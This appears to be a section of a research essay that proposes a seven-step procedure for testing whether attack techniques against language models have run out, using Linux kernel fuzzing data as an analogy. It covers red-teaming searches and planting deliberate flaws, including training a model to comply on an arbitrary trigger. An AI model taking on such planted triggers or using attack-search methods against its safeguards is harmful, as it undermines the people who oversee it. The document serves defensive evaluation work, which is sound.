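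A different method can then find what the first one missed. Google's fuzzer has tested the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, continuously since 2016. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) that AI-assisted methods found about 200 distinct crashes in the kernel. One bug had survived for more than four years because it appeared only when two distant parts of the code ran at almost exactly the same moment. Fuzzers of this kind stop spending time on code that no longer produces new results. An AI agent identified that the two parts were related and directed the fuzzer at both.

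If AI tools were exhausting the supply of bugs, projects that use the tools should eventually report fewer bugs. In the Linux kernel, security fixes have instead risen sharply, from about 3,000 a year in 2024 and 2025 to 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026 (Beale 2026, *Security Fix Dynamics*). Programmers were fixing code more than six months old at 1.5 times its normal rate in the first quarter of 2026, 2.5 times in the second and 3.9 times in the third. About a quarter of the bugs fixed in 2026 had been in the code for more than ten years, up from about 16%.

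The rate had been nearly constant for the seven years before 2026. It mostly reflected how people were searching for bugs, so it was a very poor measure of how many the kernel contained.

A better tool should find many old bugs at first, whether or not a decline follows, so the rise doesn't prove that the supply is endless. Beale expects another six to nine months of data to make the trend clearer. Fixes less than a month old needed further repair about half as often between May and September 2026 as in 2025. This may already be a sign of improvement, perhaps because AI tools catch more mistakes before programmers submit their code. Beale counts completed repairs, so a backlog would leave some known bugs out of the count.

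### A test for exhaustion

A developer could take the seven steps below to test whether the techniques for attacking a model have run out. Harmful-content jailbreaks and prompt injections would need separate tests.

| Step | Result that counts for exhaustion | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model, filters, tools and permissions | Known attacks work as often at the end of the test as at the start | The rates change, so later failures may be due to changes in the system |
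| Fix what counts as a new technique | Separate reviewers agree, and recognise techniques that somebody invented as a check | Reviewers disagree, or put the invented techniques under old headings |
| Run unrelated attackers, multiplying their budgets by ten each time | All of them stop finding new techniques, and their lists match | One attacker finds a new technique at the largest budget, or the lists differ |
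| Plant known flaws | The attackers find nearly all of them | The attackers miss many of them |
| Hold a paid contest for people | Contestants find the planted flaws but no new technique | A contestant finds a new technique |
| Wait, then try attacks that appear later | No later technique works on the frozen system | A later technique works |
| Repeat after each change to the model or its tools | Several versions in a row pass | A change opens a new technique or brings back an old one |

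A failure in the first, second or fourth step would mean the test was unreliable. In the other steps, a single new technique would refute the claim, while good results, however many, would only make it more credible.

Freezing an open-weight model is easy because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. Damianakis and Psounis's comparison of attackers on Qwen3.6-35B meets this condition. The developer of a closed model would have to keep an unrepaired private copy, as it would for capture–recapture.

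The developer has to define a new technique before the search, because a definition chosen afterwards could make almost any result look like exhaustion. Spring mentions a rule of thumb from software that two crashes usually count as one vulnerability if a single fix would remove both. A developer could apply a similar rule to language models by training a copy of the model to resist one attack, using many examples of it, and checking whether the copy also resisted another. If it did, the two attacks would count as one technique. The result would depend on the training method, so the developer would have to fix that in advance too. Existing studies rely on reviewers' judgement instead. Damianakis and Psounis came closest to meeting this requirement, with their published list and blind labelling, though people checked few of the labels.

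The search budget needs to grow by multiplication because, in fuzzing, each new batch of discoveries takes a multiple of the previous budget. Suppose an attacker finds ten new techniques each time its budget increases tenfold. If the developer extended the search by only 10%, it should expect about 0.4 new techniques. If discoveries occur at random, that search would find none about two times in three, whereas a tenfold extension would almost certainly find some.

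The attackers should search in different ways. They could include, for instance, a trained language model, a gradient method and an agent that writes its own attack programs. Nasr and colleagues used a similar range of methods, but they didn't use all of them on every defence, and they counted successes rather than distinct techniques. No published study appears to have run several unrelated attackers at steadily growing budgets until all of them stopped finding new techniques.

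### Planting flaws to measure the search

Leverett and colleagues describe measuring how much evidence a failed search for software flaws provides by deliberately inserting vulnerabilities and counting how many the testers find. Some tools do this automatically, and benchmarks such as *Magma* (2020) compare fuzzers on programs with known bugs.

For a language model, the developer would make copies of the frozen system, plant a flaw in some of them, and not tell the attackers which. If the developer plants 20 flaws and the attackers find 18, their recall, the share of planted flaws they found, is 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true recall were 68%, the attackers would find 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, they would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

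If the same attackers have found 40 real techniques, and their recall is the same for these as for planted flaws, there are between 40 and about 59 in total, so up to 19 could be missing. Finding all 20 planted flaws would raise the lower limit for recall only to 83%. To show with the same confidence that recall was at least 99%, the attackers would have to find about 370 planted flaws without missing any. Inventing that many distinct flaws would be hard, and planting ten versions of each of 37 flaws wouldn't help much, because an attacker that finds one version will probably find the others.

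The interval also applies only to flaws like the planted ones. The developer could plant a flaw by leaving out the training that protects the model against a known technique, but attackers would probably find it more easily than an unknown flaw, because the technique is already in the literature they learned from. The developer could instead train the model to comply when a request has some arbitrary feature, which might be harder to find than any natural weakness.

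The developer should use both kinds of flaw and report them separately. If the attackers found all ten familiar flaws but eight of the ten arbitrary ones, the intervals would be 69% to 100% for the familiar flaws and 44% to 97% for the arbitrary ones. The second interval is more relevant to a claim about techniques that nobody knows.

Most existing studies have not met this step because, as Kaur notes, developers rarely report such detection rates.

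### People, time and later versions

The contest should pay for new techniques. Existing contests and bounties have mostly paid for successful attacks, so contestants have a reason to reuse whatever works. A developer could instead publish a list of known techniques and keep raising the prize for a new one until somebody claimed it. Spring points to evidence that the price of software vulnerabilities responds to supply, so a large unclaimed prize would suggest that new techniques were scarce. The contestants would also need to find planted flaws, to show that skilled people had taken part and tried. Some attackers would still stay away, as with any bounty.

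The wait matters because a new idea can succeed where more searching with old ideas would not. A developer could have tested an agent early in 2026 against every known way of planting instructions and correctly found that every attack failed. The attack that Choi and colleagues published that July might still have worked on that agent half the time.

A few months may be too short a wait, since the kernel bug survived four years of continuous searching. The strength of the conclusion also depends on how many new techniques appear during the wait. If 30 appeared and all of them failed, up to about 10% of such techniques could still work. The closest existing study, by Dabas and colleagues, tested whether old techniques could describe later jailbreaks, not whether those jailbreaks would have worked on a model frozen at the cut-off date.

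The test must be repeated because repairs cause new faults. In the Linux kernel, every 100 fixes made between 2021 and 2025 led to about eight further fixes within two years, even though half of all fixes changed six lines or fewer. Retraining a language model can change every weight in it, and giving the model a new tool gives attackers another place to put text. OpenAI partly does this repeat testing by running GPT-Red against each new release, but it publishes success rates and not the list of techniques that still work.

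Models also don't stay in use for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6, so if a developer waited a year to see which new attacks worked, few people would still be using the model by then. The result would still be a useful check on the search procedure. When the developer released its next model, it could report how many techniques the same procedure had missed on earlier models and how long each had taken to appear.
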